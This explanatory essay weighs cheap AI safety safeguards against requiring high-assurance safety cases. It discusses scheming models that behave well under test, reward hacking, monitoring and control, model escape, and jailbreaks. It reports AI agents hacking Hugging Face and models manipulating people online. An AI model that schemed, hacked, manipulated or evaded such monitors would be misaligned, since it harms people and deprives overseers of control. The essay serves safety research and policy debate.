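# Basic safety measures or proof of very low risk: where extra effort reduces AI risk most

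## The two goals and the terms of the dispute

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that very capable AI systems kill a large share of humanity or that people permanently lose control of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep building more capable systems. People inside and outside these companies who worry about catastrophe have limited time, staff and computing power to prevent it, and they disagree about where to direct these resources.

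One option is to work on safeguards that are cheap and already well understood, and to get as many developers as possible to use them. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that these safeguards would cut it to 20 percent. That would remove a third of the risk but still leave a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The other option is to try to show that the risk is very low, well below 1 percent, before anyone builds or uses a dangerous system. The two overlap somewhat, since both need good tests. But a month spent on a simple monitoring tool for a careless company can't also be spent finding out whether it is possible to rule out hidden aims in a model.

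Developers face the same choice. A researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2025 made it openly, proposing about six separate safeguards, or "bumpers", and expecting that no model could subvert all of them at once. The researcher concedes that this approach mostly means doing without "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", but still thinks it is the best option if AI keeps advancing as fast as the researcher expects.

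### Where the percentages come from

Figures such as a 20 or 30 percent risk of catastrophe are personal judgements about something that has never happened, not measurements, and the people who give them often admit this. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He has also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article gives AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

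People inside the leading AI companies can be nearly as worried as outside critics. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also cites an earlier estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The article cautions that inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

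A panel gives a steadier picture than a few famous people do, though its members are still guessing. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, AI experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10 percent. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one.

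Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Extinction within ten years is a much narrower event than things going "really, really badly", so one person could consistently give 5 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. Another measure, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, leaves out a future in which people survive but have no say. But different definitions don't explain all of the spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

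When someone claims that a safeguard would cut risk from 30 to 20 percent, both numbers are that person's judgement. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent to begin with can't expect any safeguard to cut it by ten points. A strict target for very low risk also depends on judgement, because someone still has to estimate whether the risk is below it.

### What could go wrong

Four dangers come up again and again in this dispute.

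*Misalignment* means that an AI system has aims its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A misaligned AI is *scheming* if it deliberately hides its aims in order to pursue them later, for instance by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Scheming makes testing much less informative, since a scheming model and a harmless one could produce the same good results.

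*Misuse* is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

*Theft of model weights* means copying the learned numbers that make a model work. A thief with enough hardware can run the stolen model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, even if those safeguards worked well inside the company.

A measure that helps with one of these may do little for another. Better security for the model's weights keeps a foreign intelligence service from stealing them, but it doesn't change the model's aims. Anyone who wants to show that the total risk is very low has to deal with all four.

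### Basic mitigation, safety cases and the safety tax

A *basic mitigation* is a safeguard that needs few resources, is already understood and widely endorsed, and lowers risk without guaranteeing that it will be very low. Suppose a company logs what its own AI agents do on its internal systems, then has another AI model read the logs and flag anything suspicious. This might catch a clumsy attempt at sabotage. A careful schemer could get past it, and its proponents need not claim otherwise.

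A *safety case* is a structured, checkable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The idea comes from older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) count six industries in the United Kingdom that use it. An AI developer might argue that a new chatbot isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if a user tries to make it do so. The evidence would be tests in which the model fails at the dangerous tasks.

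Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to be about outcomes, which a list of good practices is not. A company could adopt every known basic mitigation and still have no safety case, because it would not have shown how much risk remains. A safety case also starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

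*High assurance* refers to how low a risk the argument has to establish. A *high-assurance safety case* might have to show that the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, is under 0.25 percent over the whole lifetime of an AI company. "Very low risk" can also mean a far stricter target. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. A company that spread a 0.25 percent allowance evenly over 25 years would have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. The illustrative target is a thousand times stricter, and it covers a single system and a much smaller disaster.

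The *safety tax* is what a developer gives up in speed, money or usefulness to be safer. If a company holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing while a rival releases its own, the tax is three months of sales and any ground it loses to the rival. The most a developer is willing or able to give up is its *safety budget*. A basic mitigation is meant to fit into almost any budget. One of the main disputes is whether a high-assurance safety case could fit into a realistic one.

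### Shlegeris's four situations

Budgets vary greatly with the company and the circumstances. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes four situations in which people might be trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. He works at Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned.

In the **safety case regime**, a developer is so cautious that the overall risk from AI would be minimal if every developer did the same. Shlegeris describes this developer as wanting less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5 percent chance of escape if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. A model would escape if, for instance, it copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control. Shlegeris notes that some developers may hope for even lower risk, but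 he thinks competition will probably make even this much caution infeasible.

The 5 percent figure is how often the safeguards would fail if the model were working against them. The 1 percent figure also takes into account that the model may never try to escape. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model would make a serious attempt, and that it could escape only by making one. If the safeguards fail 5 percent of the time, the overall risk is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. A developer that thinks an attempt is more likely needs better safeguards to stay within the same limit. An escape would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, so these figures are not directly comparable with a limit of 0.25 percent on existential risk.

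The **rushed reasonable developer** is a company that takes the danger fairly seriously but is in a huge hurry, so it has much less room to put safeguards in place carefully or to err on the side of caution when the evidence is unclear.

The **rushed unreasonable developer** is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The essay's title comes from one version of this situation, in which ten people inside the company are really concerned about misalignment while the company as a whole only claims to care about the risks of AI. The ten have some freedom to build things but very little political capital. Whatever they introduce has to take few resources and be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will roll back anything that makes their work harder.

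Shlegeris sometimes imagines this group having 3 percent of the company's computing power. Readers of the essay questioned the number, since ten people would be 1 percent of about a thousand researchers. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure said the team could get more than its share for obviously reasonable requests, such as monitoring internal AI use. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed 0.3 percent but agreed that a team could still do useful work with that. His larger objection was that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work, though he thought monitoring internal AI use after the fact would probably cause only modest trouble. People who know these companies well therefore disagree about what counts as "cheap".

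In the **existential war regime**, the developer is fighting for survival against a hostile country or other AIs, and considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover. Shlegeris thinks it should therefore be much more aggressive and accept risks that would be indefensible in peacetime. The developer may understand misalignment perfectly well and still take those risks.

### The three positions

Advocates of basic mitigation believe effort does the most good when it goes into cheap safeguards that every developer, even a careless one, will adopt.

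Advocates of high assurance hold that nobody should build or use a dangerous AI system until its developer has made a detailed, checkable argument that the risk is very low.

A third group holds that neither goal is enough without a much larger change of course, such as a halt to building AI far more capable than people. This group includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose essay *The Problem* predicts that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range of ability.

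## The case for cheap measures that every developer will adopt

The argument for concentrating on basic mitigations fits in three lines.

1. Developers will pay only a small safety tax.
2. Many measures cheap enough to fit within that tax are not yet in place.
3. So those measures offer the most risk reduction per unit of cost, and people who want to reduce the risk should work on them first.

Suppose a year of campaigning and engineering gives a package of cheap safeguards a 50 percent chance of wide adoption, and adoption would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent. The year's work then reduces the risk by five percentage points on average. Requiring every developer to prove very low risk would reduce it by nearly 30 points, but if a year's work gives that requirement only a 5 percent chance of success, the average reduction is about 1.5 points. With these invented numbers,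 the stricter demand is the better use of the year if its chance of success is above about 17 percent. People who favour cheap measures think the real chance is low, at least for some of the companies that matter.

Shlegeris thinks AI safety researchers spend far too much time on plans that assume companies will accept serious cost and inconvenience. Part of his explanation is that if company employees describe accurately how much delay their employer would tolerate, "it will sound like they're saying the company is reckless". People outside the companies, he says, are "scared of moving the Overton window", the range of policies that the public regards as reasonable, and hope that an enormous opening demand will make a smaller request look moderate. If he is right, published plans are a poor guide to what companies will do. But the outsiders may still be right to hold back, since openly discussing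 a low standard could make it easier for companies to settle for one.

### How much developers will pay

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every company at the frontier of AI to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, also expects companies to put little effort into safety, but for a different reason. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he says that too many companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He therefore rejects the view that they would all like to slow down but can't because of their rivals. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone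 who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

Karnofsky has a large personal interest in this question because his wife, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, owns significant equity in the company. His interviewer put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky said that he has never cared much about money, that he doesn't expect anyone to believe this, and that listeners should judge his arguments without trusting him. Several of his conclusions, including that a responsible company should stay in the race, would also protect the value of that stake.

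The disagreement between Benton and Karnofsky affects what to do next. If companies hold back on safety because of competition, a rule that binds all of them would raise everyone's safety budget at once, and many companies might welcome it. If most of them simply want to go fast, they would fight the rule. Some recent evidence supports the more hopeful view. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. A chief executive can want the whole industry to slow down without being willing to slow down alone, so the calls reveal little about how much any single company will give up for safety. But they are some evidence against the idea that hardly anyone in the lead wants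 to slow down.

### What is still missing

One of Karnofsky's examples of a measure that takes little effort addresses *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get credit for a task. For example, a model asked to write an app might hard-code the right answers to the tests and leave the app broken. If training rewards this, the model may learn more generally that doing what its developers don't want gets rewarded. To prevent this, developers can tell the model during training that cheating is fine and only the score matters, then tell it the opposite once people are using it. The model still cheats in training, but it isn't disobeying anyone, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Karnofsky said this "apparently somewhat works", and it requires little more than a change of instructions.

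Other measures take more work to install than they appear to. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller models that screen conversations, to stop people from tricking its chatbot into helping with chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky's 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's production systems and keep them fast and inexpensive. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partner companies selling access to the same models ran the same checks. He thinks Anthropic reached a level of protection it would not otherwise have reached, but he is "pretty uncertain" that it was worth the effort.

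It can also be hard for outsiders to know what a company lacks. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee named better security as the clearest thing the company should do, but admitted to not having tried very hard to find out what security OpenAI already had.

### What ten people could get done

The ten concerned employees in Shlegeris's scenario have the same three options that a responsible company would have. They can gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put safeguards in place, or do research towards a model that people could safely trust with further decisions. Shlegeris has thought most about safeguards. The ten keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

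The measures a safety team introduces must require little work from colleagues, but they can be complicated if the team handles the complexity itself. The team could spend months building an elaborate system that reads the logs of the company's AI agents, as long as other engineers only have to give it access to the logs. A rule that every engineer must get a second signature before giving an agent new permissions would take an afternoon to write, but colleagues would probably get rid of it within weeks. Shlegeris says this made him more excited about the methods for controlling AI that a single team can run.

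His advice depends on who is ahead. If one careless company leads the field, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt, since their own models matter less. If several companies are level and some are careless, the concerned staff at a careless one should focus on keeping it from causing a disaster and leave general research to people elsewhere. In both cases he expects far more worried people outside the careless company than inside it, so much of the useful work is preparing tools for the ten people inside to use.

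Rohin Shah's objection that almost every useful measure disrupts someone's work rested on his belief that Shlegeris vastly underestimates how complex these companies and their production systems are. Shah counts even having to pester colleagues for information as a burden, and he considers poor information flow normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. Someone, apparently Shlegeris, replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on AI that the company uses internally. Shah conceded that his experience might be skewing his view, but he would still bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him about information flow.

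The measure Shah considered feasible was monitoring internal AI use after the fact. He thought it would be easier to introduce if the same system also produced analyses the company wanted for other reasons. Another commenter similarly suggested safety measures that improve the product, for instance by catching users who trick the model into breaking its rules.

Shah guessed that the team's share of computing power would be even smaller than its share of the staff, because this kind of safety work doesn't usually need huge amounts of computing. The ten people's work is also presumably less useful to the company than what its other researchers do, or the others would already be doing it. For an unusually well-chosen group, he would raise his guess to about 1 percent. Another commenter thought Shlegeris's 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had once promised to a whole safety team, a promise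 it then broke. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 3 percent is $300 million and 0.3 percent is $30 million. But Shah's point about disruption is more serious, because a bigger budget wouldn't make a technique less disruptive.

Commenters also suggested ways the ten could lose what little freedom they have to act. The company might keep its teams isolated from one another. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers and stop hiring them. Once AI can do most of the work, the company's leaders might move the most dangerous project to a small trusted group that includes none of the ten.

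It may also be hard to find good people who want the job. Shah pointed out that ten randomly chosen safety researchers are not the same as ten good ones, and one reply granted that at least some of them would need political savvy, which is rare in the field. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they found them careless. He says most found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if their company has very few safety staff. Karnofsky leans the other way and would send eight or nine out of ten talented safety people to the most responsible company they can find. He argues that if too many went to the worst companies, being careful would no longer help a company recruit. He has also noticed that companies tend to replace departing safety staff with other employees, so a new arrival may add less than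 it seems.

### When safety per unit of cost decides what a company does

In June 2026 Shlegeris returned to the subject with Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer has to trade the safety of an AI system against its usefulness and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. One way to measure usefulness is by how fast the developer gets things done. By this measure, a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all the developer's people and computers by 20 percent.

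In the model, a developer can become safer by improving its techniques or by increasing its safety budget. Suppose a company will accept ten days of delay a year. Reading its AI agents' logs takes two days and cuts the risk by two points. Filtering dangerous material out of its training data takes eight days and cuts the risk by three points. Isolating its best models on a separate network takes 40 days and cuts the risk by six. If the cuts simply add up, the company will read the logs and filter the data, for a total of five points. If an engineer then improves the isolation technique so that it takes only eight days, the company will isolate the models instead of filtering the data, and get eight points for the same ten days. Alternatively, if the staff persuade the company to increase its safety budget to 50 days of delay, it could use all three measures without any improvement in technique,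 for a total of eleven points.

Shlegeris thinks the model works well for a company that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a rush. It also works for a company that doesn't share them, if it lets concerned staff choose the measures up to some limit on the total burden. Valuable employees who could threaten to quit are in a good position to negotiate this arrangement. They know which measures to ask for and can check whether the company adopted them.

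An awkward implication of the model is that anything that makes a cautious company more powerful, including research that makes its AI more capable, should lead it to spend more on safety. A company with a comfortable lead can more easily accept a delay. Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker than it looks, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

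The model fails when the person applying the pressure has different beliefs. Suppose the company in the example accepts its ten days of delay because a newspaper keeps criticising it, and the newspaper cares only about political bias in chatbots. The company will spend the ten days on a report about bias. The engineer who worked out how to isolate the models in eight days will then have achieved nothing, and so will the staff who raised the accepted delay to 50 days, unless they can also influence how the company uses the time.

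Shlegeris gives several realistic examples of this. Employees may get angry about things they haven't thought through. Outside assessors must focus on points they can justify to their audience. Legislators must choose specific safeguards in advance, and lobbyists may change the wording. In such cases he would judge a measure largely by how hard it is to get a company to adopt it. That depends on its cost, but also on whether people can understand the request, which groups like it and whether anyone can check that the company complied. He also prefers techniques that still work when a company makes only a half-hearted effort. This is one reason he favours *AI control* (safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned), since outsiders can test such safeguards more reliably than a model's aims.

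A law capping each company's annual risk of an AI takeover would solve the problem in principle, because the company would have to look for the cheapest way to actually reduce the risk. Shlegeris finds such a law implausible. He expects companies to run takeover risks of 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than negotiate over the figure. So if an official assessment found a company under some legal limit, he would almost certainly think the assessment was wrong.

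He still thinks that a few insiders using techniques that require little from their company are reasonably likely to be an important source of safety. But he is "less into this theory of change" than when he wrote about the ten people, and relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that years of taking a company's point of view have biased him towards asking what weak influence can achieve rather than how to bring about major changes. He still thinks some companies will do very little for safety, but he has changed his mind about how far safety advocates should take that as given.

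### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky has defended incremental work since at least 2023, when he wrote *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He prefers a playbook, a set of moves that each help somewhat even if the others fail, to a plan, which he thinks suits situations where failure is nearly certain unless several things go right. He doesn't think AI is such a situation. He names four areas where a little success would help a little and more success would help more.

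- **Alignment research**, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Modest progress could make it harder for a model to earn rewards by deceiving its supervisors. The big prize would be a method that is cheap and also works on systems far more capable than people.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Several leading companies might adopt a vague, voluntary and easily gamed standard for dangerous AI. Even this would make carelessness more embarrassing. In the best case governments would copy the standard, tighten it and enforce it internationally.
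- **A successful and careful AI company.** It could pay for safety research and try out practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could put its own AI to work on safety. Karnofsky calls this the riskiest of the four, because AI companies can do almost unlimited harm and it is difficult to tell which leaders to trust.
- **Information security.** A handful of very good people could make it slow and unreliable to steal a model. Here he sees little chance of a success so big that it would make up for failure elsewhere.

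The case for basic measures depends on humanity having some chance of avoiding disaster without an exceptional effort. Karnofsky argues that it does in *Success without dignity*, also from 2023. The title is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was doomed and could at least go down fighting. Karnofsky gives humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on AI risk stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. In the 2025 interview, he put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50 percent, even if people stay reckless.

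In the first stage of this story, companies build AI systems about as capable as people. These systems may have somewhat bad aims, but they aren't strong enough to take over, so fairly simple measures might be enough to get useful work out of them. For example, developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. In the second stage, people put vast numbers of these systems to work on making more advanced AI safe. Within a few months, these systems might do more safety research than humans have ever done. They might also produce a demonstration of danger convincing enough to bring strict regulation.

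He compares an incomplete set of safeguards to a bednet with large holes in it, which may still keep someone from getting malaria.

Karnofsky lists three ways the story could fail. AI might advance past human ability too quickly for anyone to put human-level systems to use. Even human-level AI might be very hard to build without giving it ambitious aims of its own. Or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even though well-behaved ones greatly outnumber them. He considers each of these plausible but less than 50 percent likely. Taken together, though, they could still make the story more likely to fail than not. If each had a 40 percent chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one was true. The remaining 22 percent is still consistent with his original claim of more than 10 percent.

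In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that nobody had seen models on the loose trying to set up copies of themselves that people couldn't shut down. Benton has since described hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. Neither incident was an attempt to take over, but both make it harder to assume that simple measures will be enough at the first stage. A commenter on the Redwood Research post added that many monitoring systems are software that a skilled AI hacker could attack, so cheap safeguards might lose much of their benefit as AI gets better at hacking.

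More recently, Karnofsky has said that companies should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He thinks burdensome requirements with small benefits take up the time of people who would otherwise be doing more important safety work, lead staff who find them unreasonable to try to satisfy their wording and ignore their purpose, and make a wider group of people resent safety measures in general. He adds that things might be different if there were strong and broad political will to slow AI down as much as safety required.

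### The comparison with cage-free eggs

Karnofsky's model for how cheap measures spread comes from farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy started working on the subject, many activists were handing out leaflets promoting veganism or hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. The campaigners it funded instead asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. As he tells it, ten protesters would turn up, and the company would sign because it disliked the publicity. Each pledge made the next easier to get. He calls this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme, and says it worked only because the change was cheap for companies and meaningfully helped the hens.

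A pledge is worth little if the company doesn't keep it. Karnofsky called compliance "pretty good, like 50%, maybe more", and said that broken pledges led to more protests. His estimate was offhand, his organisation had funded the campaigns, and he didn't say whether he was counting companies, pledges or hens.

Half compliance would also have different consequences for AI than for hens. If half the companies keep their word, the hens that supply them are better off whatever the other half do. But a catastrophe caused by one careless AI company would kill the careful companies' customers too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, similarly worried that the worst of the leading AI systems might determine the outcome for everyone. Karnofsky replied that law-abiding people usually keep criminals in check because they have far more resources, even though criminals have fewer scruples. He would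 expect the same if the three most successful AI companies took decent precautions and their systems helped to detect and stop dangerous ones. But he admitted that "we do have a problem" if the careless companies are not behind.

Karnofsky also expects AI companies to be harder to embarrass than food companies. Wiblin gave the example of xAI, whose chatbot Grok began to identify itself as Hitler after an update. The press covered it widely, but xAI carried on. Karnofsky puts more hope in competition for talented staff, who may not want to work for a company with a bad reputation. He also thinks deciding what to ask for is a larger part of the work with AI companies than with food companies. Someone has to find the many ways a promising idea fails and fix them until the result is easy enough for a rival to copy.

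GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's revised safety policy drops the company's commitment to pause but commits it to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is more effective and costs about the same to implement. Laws could then require other companies to adopt such safeguards. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do.

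Even so, he doesn't believe voluntary measures can make the risk low. Companies are building systems that could be very dangerous, and nobody has worked out how to make them safe. He told 80,000 Hours that high assurance would require an end to the race and rules that everyone has to follow.

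## The case for requiring proof of very low risk

Advocates of high assurance are just as pessimistic about voluntary measures, so they conclude that the law should require a safety case. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a company would have to produce.

### Building a safety case

Clymer and colleagues worked out an AI version of the method in *Safety Cases*. It has six steps.

1. Describe the whole system, including the models, the other software and the people who watch over them, and say what the company wants to do with it. For example, it might want to give 1,000 volunteers access through a chat window.
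2. Replace the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with a list of specific events that must not happen, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.
3. Justify the assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves. If the argument assumes that thieves can't steal the weights, outside experts could test this by trying to break in.
4. Divide the system into small groups of models and software, such as an agent and the "watchdog" model that checks its output.
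5. Estimate the chance that any one group causes a forbidden event by itself.
6. Estimate the chance that several groups cause one together.

The fifth step needs an argument that each group is safe, and the paper describes four kinds by comparing the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond's owner could argue that it is safe because the robber is a baby who can't walk (*inability*), is in jail (*control*), or is committed to following the law (*trustworthiness*). The owner could also hire a security firm and rely on its manager's word that the diamond is safe (*deference*). For AI, deference means relying on an AI adviser that has earned people's trust.

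Inability is the easiest of these to argue. Experts list the ways a model could cause a disaster and design harmless tasks that require the same skills. They then train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and check that it still fails. Without the training, the model might fail only because it was prompted badly or was deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence, but they expected it to become unavailable as AI improved, since a model able to do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous skills too. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, so developers of leading models can no longer easily argue that their models are incapable of a serious cyberattack.

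The paper rates sixteen arguments on how soon a company could use them, how strong they could be and whether they would still work for very powerful AI. None gets full marks on all three.

The sixth step covers dangers that tests of a single agent would miss. Many agents might attack at once, leaving people no time to learn from the first attempt. Agents that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to break its rules, might spread from model to model like a computer virus.

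### A worked example

A company can give each claim in its safety case a probability and combine them. Suppose it wants to use an AI agent for a year, and the regulator's limit is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The company has found three ways a catastrophe could happen. For two of them, it estimates a 0.02 percent chance that thieves steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and a 0.03 percent chance that a user causes one with the agent's help.

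The third possibility is that the agent causes a catastrophe on its own initiative. For this, Clymer and colleagues multiply the chance that the agent makes a competent attempt by the chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. Suppose the company stages 100 trial attacks. It catches 90, two succeed, and eight fail without anyone noticing. If the company would shut everything down after the first attempt it caught, the chance that a success comes first is

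P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)] = 2 / (2 + 90), or about 2.2 percent.

The company believes there is only a 1 percent chance that the agent would ever make an attempt, so this part of the risk is about 0.02 percent. (The formula treats attempts as independent. A real agent might learn from the failures nobody noticed, so the paper suggests allowing it some practice attempts before the count begins.)

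The general rule for combining two possibilities is P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)][1 − P(B)]. With numbers this small, the company can just add them. The total is 0.07 percent, and the agent passes.

Then a reviewer objects to the 1 percent estimate. The company based it on tests in which the agent behaved well, but a scheming agent would also have behaved well. The reviewer thinks 20 percent is more reasonable.

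| How the catastrophe happens | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the model | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| A user misuses the agent | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The agent acts on its own | 0.02% | 0.43% |
| Total | 0.07% | 0.48% |

The total is now nearly five times the limit because of one weak claim. Even perfect security and a perfect defence against misuse would only bring it down to 0.43 percent. To pass, the company needs better evidence about the agent's aims, or monitoring that catches about 400 attacks for every one that succeeds.

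Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a *defeater*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. The reviewer's objection is an undercutting defeater, because the reviewer accepts the test results but denies that they support the conclusion. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a finding that someone graded the tests wrongly. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a log of the agent trying to escape.

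The company may also have missed something. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that it has overlooked a fourth way things could go wrong, one with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. That possibility adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated risk, which is twice the limit. Physicists faced the same problem before the first atomic bomb test. They calculated that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but most of the remaining risk was arguably that their calculation was wrong.

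### Why developers should have to prove it

The main argument for requiring a safety case is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. If a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and the results are inconclusive, a rule that requires proof of safety makes it stop, while a policy that calls for action only when tests reveal a danger lets it go ahead. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, criticises scaling policies built around dangerous-capability tests for reversing this burden, because they allow development to continue until the danger already exists.

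In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set a separate limit on the probability of each type of harm. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't specify a time period for these figures, so it is unclear how strict the limits are.

Supporters of requiring proof of very low risk use nuclear power as their main precedent. Designers of American reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the same precedent to argue that the technical staff of such a project should have to convince its board before passing each of a series of thresholds.

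The American limit on cancer risk near nuclear reactors applies to the size of the added risk. It is 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans already face, as Wasil and colleagues explain for deaths in reactor accidents. *Taking control* misstates the limit, saying that a reactor must have less than a 0.1 percent chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby.

Making developers do the work is also practical, because they know more about their systems than any regulator does. Buhl and colleagues doubt that regulators could write a list of adequate safety practices for technology that changes this fast. A company that only has to follow a list also has no incentive to invent better practices.

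If a company can't sell its model until it has shown what the model is really aiming at, it has a strong commercial reason to pay for research on that question. Wasil and colleagues describe a test that such research might have to pass. Someone trains 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive, and chooses inputs on which they all behave identically. The developer must identify the deceptive ones using only what happens inside them. A tool that could do this would currently bring a company little extra revenue, but under a strict rule the company might not be able to release its next model without one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and predicts that developers would compete to produce the most thorough safety cases, partly to reassure business customers.

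A common standard could also reduce the incentive to race. A company that finishes training three months before its rival gains nothing if it then needs a year to show that its model is safe and the rival needs only six months. But this only works between companies subject to the rule. A developer in a country without such a rule could still release its model as soon as it was ready, and would face less competition.

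Finally, if a company tries to make a safety case and fails, everyone can see how far it is from showing that its system is safe. Adam Scholl, who argued for safety cases in a 2024 discussion with Shlegeris, pointed out that most estimates of AI risk amount to someone saying they don't know but it's probably in double digits. Nobody would accept such an estimate from a bridge designer. Another participant suggested introducing the requirement while it was still easy to meet, so that it would already be normal by the time a company wanted to release something really dangerous. Someone else replied that asking companies to wait until they had a real safety case was probably infeasible, because they and their governments coordinate too poorly.

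A requirement to prove very low risk depends on someone setting the limit. Before revising its policy in 2026, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the promise down because Anthropic had not said what an acceptable level was.

### When the danger is an adversary

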